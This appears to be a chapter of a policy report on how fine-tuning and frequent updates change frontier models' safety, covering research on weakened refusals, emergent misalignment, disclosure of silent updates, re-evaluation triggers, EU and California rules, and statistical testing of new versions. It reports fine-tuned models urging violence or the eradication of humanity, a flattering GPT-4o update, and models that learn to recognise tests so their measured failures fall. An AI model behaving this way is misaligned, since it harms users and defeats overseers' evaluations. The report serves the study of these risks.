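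Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that even harmless training data could weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a common set of ordinary instructions and answers, then tried 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the responses from 1 to 5. The share with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a Llama 2 model. Mixing safety examples into the training data brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate down only to about 20%. The models are now out of date, but the finding changed how researchers thought about fine-tuning, because developers who train on harmless data would have no reason to suspect a problem. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think that most well-intentioned developers who deploy a model weakened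 in this way are probably unaware of it.

Later work complicates this finding. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless data, mostly school mathematics, science and reading questions, and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts. Safety generally got worse early in fine-tuning and then improved. By the end, only the smallest model was more harmful on average than before fine-tuning, and one had become safer.

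Some of the apparent harm was a measurement error. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions also replied to dangerous requests with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The conclusions also changed with the choice of test questions and judge. A customer can't conclude from these small models that fine-tuning on harmless data is safe, or assume that it always does damage.

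### Narrow training with broad effects

A second line of research concerns training data that is bad in one narrow respect. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after training on insecure code, sometimes gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Some suggested violence, and others argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure better indicates how broad the effect was, because the researchers had not picked those questions for their results.

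When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad effect disappeared, so the code alone can't explain the effect. One theory is that the model already contains something like a malicious character, which the training strengthens. The 2026 paper supports this theory with an experiment in which suppressing a small set of internal patterns during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

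Training on data other than code can have the same effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised the misaligned share of Llama 3.3 70B's answers from zero to 40.7%. A firm that fine-tunes a model on bad financial advice might check only its financial answers.

How much a model changes varies enormously. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models with public weights on each of 13 datasets known for this effect. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and excluded questions on the subject of the training data. If a model misbehaves at a rate r before training and r′ afterwards, its shift is

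(r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A shift of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. For example, a model that goes from 20% to 60% has a shift of 0.5, because that is half the distance to 100%. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B and had no clear relation to model size. Control models that learned good answers to the same prompts hardly changed, which suggests that the bad answers caused the shift.

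Both extreme results are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on general ability tests, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen may have escaped because the fine-tuning method reached only some parts of its unusual design. If so, a different method might affect it much more. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once and relied on AI judges.

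Their most useful result for a customer is that the short test used in most earlier studies can miss changes in a model's behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misaligned rate of 0.00 on the test's eight questions, so a customer who ran only that test could easily conclude that nothing had changed. Yet the shift for discrimination was 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the short test, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

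In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the phenomenon but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Other researchers had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the damage, but most of this apparent recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues accounted for the length of the answers. These findings make the size of the effect harder to predict, which is another reason not to infer a fine-tuned model's behaviour from the original system card.

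### The "Silent Updates" study

Customers could allow for many of these changes if they knew which version they were using and which version the developer had tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines whether customers can find this out. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects a system's behaviour and is not publicly disclosed. The change can be to filters, prompts or routing as well as to weights.

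The study covers nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Its scorecard has 29 questions in seven groups, covering version names, release notes, differences between chatbot and API, the retirement of old models, links between safety tests and versions, reproducibility, and support for outside monitoring. Most questions are worth one point for a yes, but some, such as the one on length of notice before a model is retired, are worth more. The maximum is 37 points, or fewer for companies without a chatbot.

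One researcher scored everything from public documents and ordinary API access, using archived pages to reconstruct earlier policies. A co-author then checked whether the more than 270 entries of evidence justified the scores. Whenever all nine companies scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for a counterexample.

The average was 16.4 points. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8, though access to Meta's API was restricted for part of the study, so the researchers couldn't check everything. The individual counts reveal more than the totals:

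| Practice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps public release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Compares safety between versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documents how customers can stay on one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| Reports changes in an existing model's behaviour | 3 or 4 of 9 (the paper gives both figures) |
| Permits outside benchmarking in its terms | 3 of 9 |
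| Publishes a list of which version each general name points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags changes that affect safety in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact tested version, in a form customers can request | 1 of 9, and only partly |
| Discloses which dated version its chatbot is running | 0 of 7 |
| Lets outsiders match an API response to the safety tests of that version | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to a particular model version | 0 of 9 |

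Most of the companies publish real safety results, but no outsider can confirm that those results describe the model customers now use. Abraham and Bucknall compare this to a break in the chain of custody, the record that links evidence in court to the place where the police found it.

Even thorough documentation can leave it unclear which version of a model was tested. OpenAI documented GPT-5 thoroughly, and its system card reports safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". API customers, however, can request a dated version, "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card doesn't state which dated version produced the scores. Anthropic came closest to providing this information. It stated that it had run the evaluations for Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released version, which has a fixed name. For some dangerous abilities, though, it reported the highest score from several internal versions,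 including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate what a model can do, but it doesn't give the score of the released version.

General names, or aliases, cause more confusion because a developer can redirect them from one version to another. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and over 19 months it released ten versions under that name. A company that tested the first version and did not change its software would have ended up relying on a model it had never tested. Google also has automatically updated names for Gemini models, which it says always point to the latest stable version.

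These two examples are not really silent updates by the study's own definition, because DeepSeek recorded the changes in its release notes and Google warns customers in its documentation. They show that a model can change while its name stays the same, not that either company hid anything. Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure and did not count undisclosed updates, so their scorecard doesn't show how often silent updates happen.

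A model with the same name can also behave differently depending on which company hosts it. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so an identical request to GPT-5 may get an answer from one and a refusal from the other. OpenAI's published refusal rate might therefore be too low for Azure customers, though roughly right for everyone else. Rounding off a model's weights to save memory can also affect its answers, but of the seven hosting services in the study, only Together AI disclosed how far it had done this. Another host, Replicate, identifies each version by a hash, so customers can check that a version hasn't changed since they tested it. This shows that fixed version labels are technically possible, even if some developers would find them inconvenient.

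Some of the scoring is debatable. Of the six developers marked as restricting benchmarks, only Cohere explicitly forbids them. The other five prohibit using their models to build competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall argue that such clauses could cover benchmarking. That may be so, but outsiders regularly publish scores for these companies' models. Using one content policy for every model also seems reasonable, since customers need to learn only one set of rules, though it makes it harder to establish which revision applied during a test.

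The zero for matching responses to safety tests is more serious, even though the standard is demanding. To meet it, a company would have to let outsiders confirm the weights, system prompt and filters, which it has good reasons to keep private. But a company can publish the date a system prompt changed without revealing the prompt. The researchers collected most of the companies' documents in May 2026, and practices may have improved since.

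### Why developers update so often

Frequent updates also repair faults. OpenAI reduced the harm from the flattering version of GPT-4o by changing its system prompt on the Sunday night after the launch. On Monday it began restoring the old weights, which took about a day. If it had needed to repeat every safety test before changing the prompt, hundreds of millions of people might have kept using the worse version for longer. Safeguards need quick repairs too. The hypothetical developer in the misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues fixes weaknesses daily, and its argument would fail if each fix had to wait weeks for approval.

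In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) argue that models in high-stakes uses such as medicine and finance need regular updates to be used safely, because new weaknesses are found and new regulations are introduced. They add that full retesting is often impractical because it takes too much computing power or time, or requires data that is no longer available.

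A repair can cause new errors. In August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the part of its software that selects tokens and removed an old workaround that seemed unnecessary. The workaround had been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding probable tokens, and removing it exposed customers to that fault. An urgent repair may well be worth that risk, but a change meant to make answers shorter or a program faster can usually wait for more testing.

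Going back to an earlier version is the safest quick repair because the developer already has test results and months of experience with it. OpenAI had this evidence when it returned to the old GPT-4o, but its Sunday night change to the system prompt created a combination of model and prompt that it presumably had little time to test. The prompt change was still sensible as a stopgap for a day or two.

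Some fixes are too urgent to wait for full retesting, but developers can still disclose them. A developer can fix a dangerous fault at once and publish a dated note about it the same day, leaving out any detail that would help an attacker. Customers who rely on the model for sensitive work would then know to check it again.

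## Keeping the evidence valid from one version to the next

A developer that fixes a fault within a day can't first repeat months of tests, so it must decide which old results still apply. A result still applies to the new version if the change could not plausibly have affected what the test measured.

Suppose a company has measured how well a model plans cyberattacks, with refusals off and the best tools its testers could find. If the company then tightens a filter, the result still shows roughly what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, but the refusal rate, which depends on the filter, is out of date. If the company instead gives the model a new tool, the capability result may be too low. Further training can change both the model's capability and its refusal rate, so the company needs at least a quick check of every claim that depends on the weights. Evidence about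 the company itself, such as how fast its staff respond to alerts, remains valid after all these changes.

Evidence can also go out of date while the model stays the same, as it did when OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings.

### What should trigger new tests

A re-evaluation trigger is a rule that says which change to a model, or how much time, requires new tests. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for a hypothetical developer, contains a long list of them. The developer runs light, possibly automated tests at each doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and after each phase of post-training, which is the training that follows the first large run. It also tests before it gives new teams or new tools access, before it uses the model for significant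 internal work, and when the model shows new abilities on benchmarks. METR does not present the template as its recommendation, and it leaves a blank where the developer should justify its choice of triggers. That blank is hard to fill, because every trigger misses something:

| Trigger | Example of a rule | A change it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A new assessment every six months | An update released the week after an assessment |
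| Added training compute | Tests at each doubling | A short round of fine-tuning that weakens refusals |
| Measured gain in ability | Tests when benchmark scores rise | A model that becomes more flattering or deceptive but no more capable |
| New tools or users | Tests before the model can read email | A fault in the software that serves the model |
| Incidents | Tests after serious harm or a near miss | A weakness that attackers have found and kept secret |

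Training compute is an easy trigger to measure but a poor guide to behaviour. A developer that tests at every doubling will test three times as training grows from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, but not after a last phase that adds 5%, even though that phase may teach the model when to refuse. A rule based on measured ability requires a test to find out whether a test is due. Incidents are the most convincing trigger, but they come after the failure. Testing on a fixed schedule catches slow changes in the world around the model, such as better attack methods, but some of the tests will find nothing new.

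Developers can run cheap tests after every change and expensive ones when the cheap tests show a difference. This works only if the cheap tests cover the behaviour that changed. OpenAI tested the flattering version of GPT-4o before launch, but none of its tests measured flattery.

### The European rules on updates

The EU Code of Practice combines triggers in this way. Its safety rules, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points the developer chooses and justifies. The developer may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing power used per answer, or tools. The results can lead to a full assessment, in which the developer need not repeat earlier work that is "still appropriate". The Code leaves that judgment to the developer.

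A developer must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. The Code gives five examples:

- One of the conditions that the developer named in advance has come true.
- The model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) or affordances (what its tools and surroundings let it do) have changed or will change materially.
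- People use the model, or build it into products, in a materially different way.
- This model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- New developments cast doubt on the old tests, for example because testing methods have improved.

A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the full assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. If the change has another cause, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them. The AI Office gets the new report, with a list of what changed and why, within five business days of the report's confirmation.

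A company must also send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It is exempt if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the company will launch a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than another. The one-month exemption relies on a forecast, and planned launches sometimes fall through, as GPT-6.1 Astra's did.

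OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is more loosely worded. Every six months OpenAI will "determine whether to update" the report, and it considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not *materially* changed. This exemption doesn't mention propensities or affordances. A model that had become more deceptive but not more capable would need a new report at the six-month mark under the Code's wording, but it could qualify for OpenAI's exemption unless the company updated the report for another reason, such as a serious incident. The difference may be only loose drafting, but it could matter, because the April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the model's propensities.

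### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code lets a developer reuse evidence from one model for another. The model that supplies the evidence must be a "safe reference model". It must either have gone through the full assessment, with an acceptable result and a Model Report, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

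The new model must then pass a separate comparison for each risk. It passes only if the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen and knows of no difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities. The developer may ignore a small gain that doesn't materially increase the risk. Where the developer is unsure, it must allow a wide enough safety margin.

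A model that passes for every identified risk is exempt from the six-month update, and METR's template also waives outside evaluators' access for it. These exemptions are valuable to a company that sells smaller or cheaper versions of a model it has already assessed.

The benchmarks are a weak point because many are saturated, and a new model that ties with the reference at 98% may be well ahead on harder tests. Models from before July 2025 are another weak point because they can serve as references without having been assessed under the Code. Most are weaker than current models, though, so few new frontier models will score as low as they do.

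The rules guard against long chains of comparisons. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, so a model that skipped part of it presumably can't be the reference for the next one. If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because someone finds a serious danger in it, a developer relying on it has six months to find another or do the skipped work. The developer can keep selling its model during those six months, which is a long time when the model's safety argument has lost its basis.

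### "Substantially modified" in California

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a transparency report for a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law sets this single threshold without giving a number for "substantially", and leaves large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide. OpenAI's governance framework doesn't use the phrase "substantially modified". It says that lighter tests may be run after an updated model is released, or when there is reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed.

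A change below the threshold needs no new transparency report, even if many such changes came before it. By contrast, the European Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, treat everything a developer does to a model after the large pre-training run starts as part of one lifecycle, and the duty to assess risk covers all of it. A developer therefore can't avoid the duty by arguing that an update is too small to count as a new model.

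Both systems rely on the developer to recognise when a change is important. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle, so it would probably have judged in good faith that the new version was neither "substantially modified" nor "materially" different.

### When a customer changes the model

Under EU rules, a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider, with a provider's legal duties, if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, stresses that this test never applies to the original developer.

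The Commission is concerned with significant changes in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it uses compute as a proxy for them. The downstream company often won't know how much compute the original model took. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if the company can't estimate the figure either, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

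A company over the threshold normally has to document only its own modification, including the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties for systemic-risk models and must notify the Commission, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Few companies will reach the limit, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. Suppose training the original model took 10²⁶ operations, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁵, and a bank fine-tunes the model on ten million tokens of correspondence. If the model has 100 billion parameters, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a five-millionth of the limit. Yet Qi and colleagues found that a little fine-tuning can be enough to weaken refusals. The rule therefore almost never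 covers the kind of change most likely to remove safeguards, because that kind is among those that need the least compute.

The high threshold still has a good justification, since most fine-tuning is harmless and a small firm that trains a model to write in its house style could not carry out a frontier developer's assessment. But it leaves a gap in responsibility, because the bank is not the model's provider and the original developer may not know what the bank did. The Code partly fills the gap by listing "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the sources of risk that the original developer should consider. That developer should therefore ask before release how easily others could undo its safeguards. A developer that runs the fine-tuning service itself can also rerun its refusal tests on each customer's version before making it available, which would catch this kind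 of damage.

### Showing that a new version is no worse

Developers often compare two versions and report "no significant difference", which is weak evidence because the smaller the test, the more likely it is to miss a real difference. If the old version fails 1% of the time and the new one 2%, a comparison with 300 prompts per version would miss the doubling about three times in four.

Medical researchers deal with this by means of non-inferiority tests. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest worsening it would accept, and the new version passes only if the data rule out anything worse. Say the old failure rate is 1% and the margin is half a percentage point. The developer wants at most a 5% chance of passing a version that is exactly half a point worse, and an 80% chance (the test's power) of passing one that is just as good as the old. The number of independent prompts each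 version needs is about

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 0.842)² / δ²,

where p is the failure rate, δ is the margin, 1.645 comes from the 5% limit and 0.842 from the 80% power. With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, n is about 4,900. If the old version fails on 49 of its 4,900 prompts, the new one can fail on at most 56 and still pass.

Halving the margin to a quarter of a point quadruples the number of prompts to about 19,600 per version. The developer also needs more prompts if the new version is slightly worse than the old one. A version that fails 1.2% of the time is still within the original half-point margin, but the developer needs about 15,000 prompts per version for an 80% chance of passing it. A developer that rejects good versions one time in five will be tempted to loosen the margin, so it should write the margin down before the test.

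Giving both versions the same prompts saves work when the versions fail on many of the same ones. If they share half their failures, only about 1% of prompts produce different results between versions, and running about 2,500 prompts on both is enough. If their failures barely overlap, using the same prompts adds almost no precision.

### Small steps that add up

A model can still deteriorate over a series of such tests. If each version's failure rate can be up to half a percentage point higher than the previous version's, ten updates could raise it from 1% to 6% without breaking the rule.

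That worst case is unlikely because an update that is half a point worse passes only one time in 20. An update that is 0.2 points worse is a more realistic danger. With 4,900 prompts, it passes on the first try about four times in ten, and a developer whose candidate fails can adjust it and try again. Ten of these updates would raise the failure rate from 1% to 3%, although the developer could truthfully report after each that the new version had passed its test against the previous one.

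The remedy is to compare every version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor. With a half-point margin over the original 1%, the limit is 1.5%, which the third update in this example would exceed at 1.6%. The comparison with the predecessor is still useful because it shows which update caused the increase.

To maintain a fixed reference, the company has to keep the old weights and harness working so it can run the old version on new prompts. If it changes the AI judge that grades the answers, it has to grade the old answers again, or a stricter judge will make the new model look worse by comparison. It may eventually need a new reference, because a three-year-old model is a poor standard for agents that do work it could never attempt. The company should replace the reference only after a full assessment and a recorded decision, or the standard itself will drift.

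### Regression tests and changed outcomes

A regression test checks that something that used to work still works. Abbas and colleagues recommend running every update on two sets of prompts, a persistent set that stays the same and a fresh set that reflects changed conditions. The persistent set makes versions comparable, but developers learn which prompts are in it and may fix the responses to those prompts without fixing the underlying fault. A fresh set avoids this problem but covers only what its writers thought to include.

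They also propose counting how often the outcome changes between consecutive versions:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)].

Here x is a request and g is what version t or t + 1 of the system does with it, such as answering it, declining it, passing it to a person or authorising an action. D picks up changes that do not show up in an average. Suppose the old version wrongly authorises 100 of 10,000 requests and the new one wrongly authorises a different 100. The error rate is 1% for both versions, but D is 2%, and an engineer can read the 200 requests to see who is now at risk.

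A high D is not necessarily bad, because the new version may be correcting old mistakes. Models also vary from run to run, so the developer should run the old version twice to measure how much of D is due to chance. The main limitation, as Abbas and colleagues point out, is that D can't detect a change in the content of an answer. GPT-4o answered people both before and after the update that made it flattering, so D would have been zero on most requests. Abbas and colleagues therefore pair D with scoring for correctness. Their paper is conceptual, and they have not measured how well the method works in practice.

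### Safety cases that change with the model

An aircraft maker can freeze a design and keep its safety case. Lee and colleagues note that a company building on another firm's language model can't do this, because the model may change outside the company's control, sometimes without notice.

Their pattern for continuously changing systems is part of a larger scheme in which software links each claim in the safety case to live measurements and updates the case after each round of design or testing. They describe three components: a builder that assembles the case and stores its versions, a validator that a government body or accredited outsider uses to check the case, and a registry where overseers can trace its changes.

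The benefit is easiest to see in the misuse case by Clymer and colleagues, which depends on how much extra time an attacker must spend because of the safeguards. If the developer replaces a classifier, it can see from the link between claim and evidence that the red team's old measurement is out of date, while the estimate of how many people attempt such an attack is unaffected. The developer then reruns one test instead of rebuilding the case.

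But software can only track dependencies that someone has recorded. If nobody recorded that a claim about refusals depends on the system prompt, the claim will still look valid after the prompt changes. Automatic updating can also keep the numbers current after the argument has stopped making sense. For example, if a model learns to recognise the test, its measured failure rate may fall, and the dashboard will show an improvement. Someone still has to reread the argument from time to time, preferably someone who did not write it.

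### Limits on how far the weights may move

All these methods test a version after the developer has made it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues try to guarantee in advance that an update will preserve a chosen property. Their *Provably Safe Model Updates* treats a model's weights as a point θ in a space with one dimension per weight. The method looks for a region T around that point in which every possible model meets the requirement:

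for every θ′ in T, E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ.

The function φ measures failure on an input x with correct answer y, and E is its average over such inputs. In the experiments φ is one minus accuracy, so δ = 0.1 would mean at least 90% accuracy. In the simplest version, T is a box that gives each weight a permitted interval. If a weight of 0.40 is allowed to range from 0.35 to 0.47 and training pushes it to 0.52, the method moves it back to 0.47. The guarantee then holds regardless of the data or training method that produced the update. A larger region leaves more room to learn, but finding the largest is intractable, so the method approximates it.

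The region also solves the problem of drift because it is fixed. A model whose weights are inside T still meets the original limit, however many updates it has had. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that developers could use such regions to enforce terms of use on downstream users. That might help with the bank's fine-tuning if the developer ran the training, but nobody could enforce the region on weights already downloaded.

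The guarantee covers only the property that someone specified, measured on one kind of input. A region certified for accuracy on hate speech gives no assurance about deception, and a developer can't write down φ for a failure it hasn't thought of. Because the method estimates the average from a finite sample, the guarantee also has a small, stated probability of being wrong. It covers only changes to the weights, not a new system prompt or tool. The researchers report that the method matched or beat existing ways of preventing forgetting in tests on handwritten digits, small images, hate-speech classification and adaptation to several languages. These tasks are very different from what a frontier agent does, and for now the idea is more useful as a model of what a real guarantee would look like than as something a developer could apply to Astra.

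### A report per version or a report on all models

A company can organise its record by version or by date. With a report for each version, every claim is easy to trace because it refers to one set of weights. But companies release versions quickly. DeepSeek released ten under one name in 19 months. A developer that wrote a full report for each would probably copy most of it from the previous one, and outdated claims can survive that way. Readers would also have to add up the small changes themselves.

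Anthropic's risk reports instead assess its models' risks at set intervals. This suits risks that don't arise from any single launch, since a company's models work together, help train their successors and may be in use internally long before their public release. A periodic report can also reveal a slow decline by comparing this year's models with last year's. Anthropic's August argument that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" rests partly on experience with earlier models, so it wouldn't fit well in a report on one version.

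The disadvantage is delay. OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within four days of releasing it, so that version could have been released and withdrawn between two reports. A claim about "our models" may also become false when the company releases another. Unless the company says at each launch whether the last risk report still holds, readers can't tell which versions the report's conclusions cover.

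The Code lets a company write one Model Report for several models if their assessments make sense only together, but requires it to describe the differences in risk between versions. It makes sense for a company to write a short dated entry for every version, stating what changed, which tests it repeated and which old results it is relying on, and to do a full assessment against the fixed reference every few months. The short entries would take little extra work, since the company needs the same information to decide whether to release the version.

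### Approving changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices have faced the same conflict between frequent updates and slow reviews. In the United States, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to a device normally has to submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since a change in the law at the end of 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer may then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

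The FDA's guidance for AI software divides the plan into three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out a protocol for each change, covering the data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will deliver the update and inform users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another. For software that finds tumours on scans, a plan might allow retraining on images from two more makes of scanner if the new version still finds at least 92% of tumours on each. The device must keep its intended use, and the earlier approval doesn't cover a change that falls outside the plan or fails its tests.

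The law also prevents a form of drift. When another manufacturer seeks clearance by comparing its product with a device that has such a plan, it must use the version of that device from before any changes under the plan.

Some changes to a frontier model would fit this scheme. A developer could agree in advance that it may replace a misuse filter if the model's weights stay the same, the new filter blocks at least as many attacks as the reference version, the rate of wrongful refusals rises by no more than half a percentage point, and the old filter can be restored immediately. The developer could then repair a weakness in hours because the argument for the change would already be written. Updates to serving software and small edits to a system prompt might qualify too.

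Further training is much harder to approve in advance. The tumour software has one job and a known measure of success, whereas a new round of training may give a frontier model abilities that no plan mentions. The flattering version of GPT-4o would probably have passed under a plan written in early 2025, because the plan would have lacked a relevant test. The scheme also needs someone who can reject the plan. The FDA can do this for devices, but developers send Model Reports to the AI Office without needing its approval to release a model, and California requires only publication. Until that changes, a frontier developer's change control plan would be a voluntary commitment, though outsiders could check whether the company had kept it.
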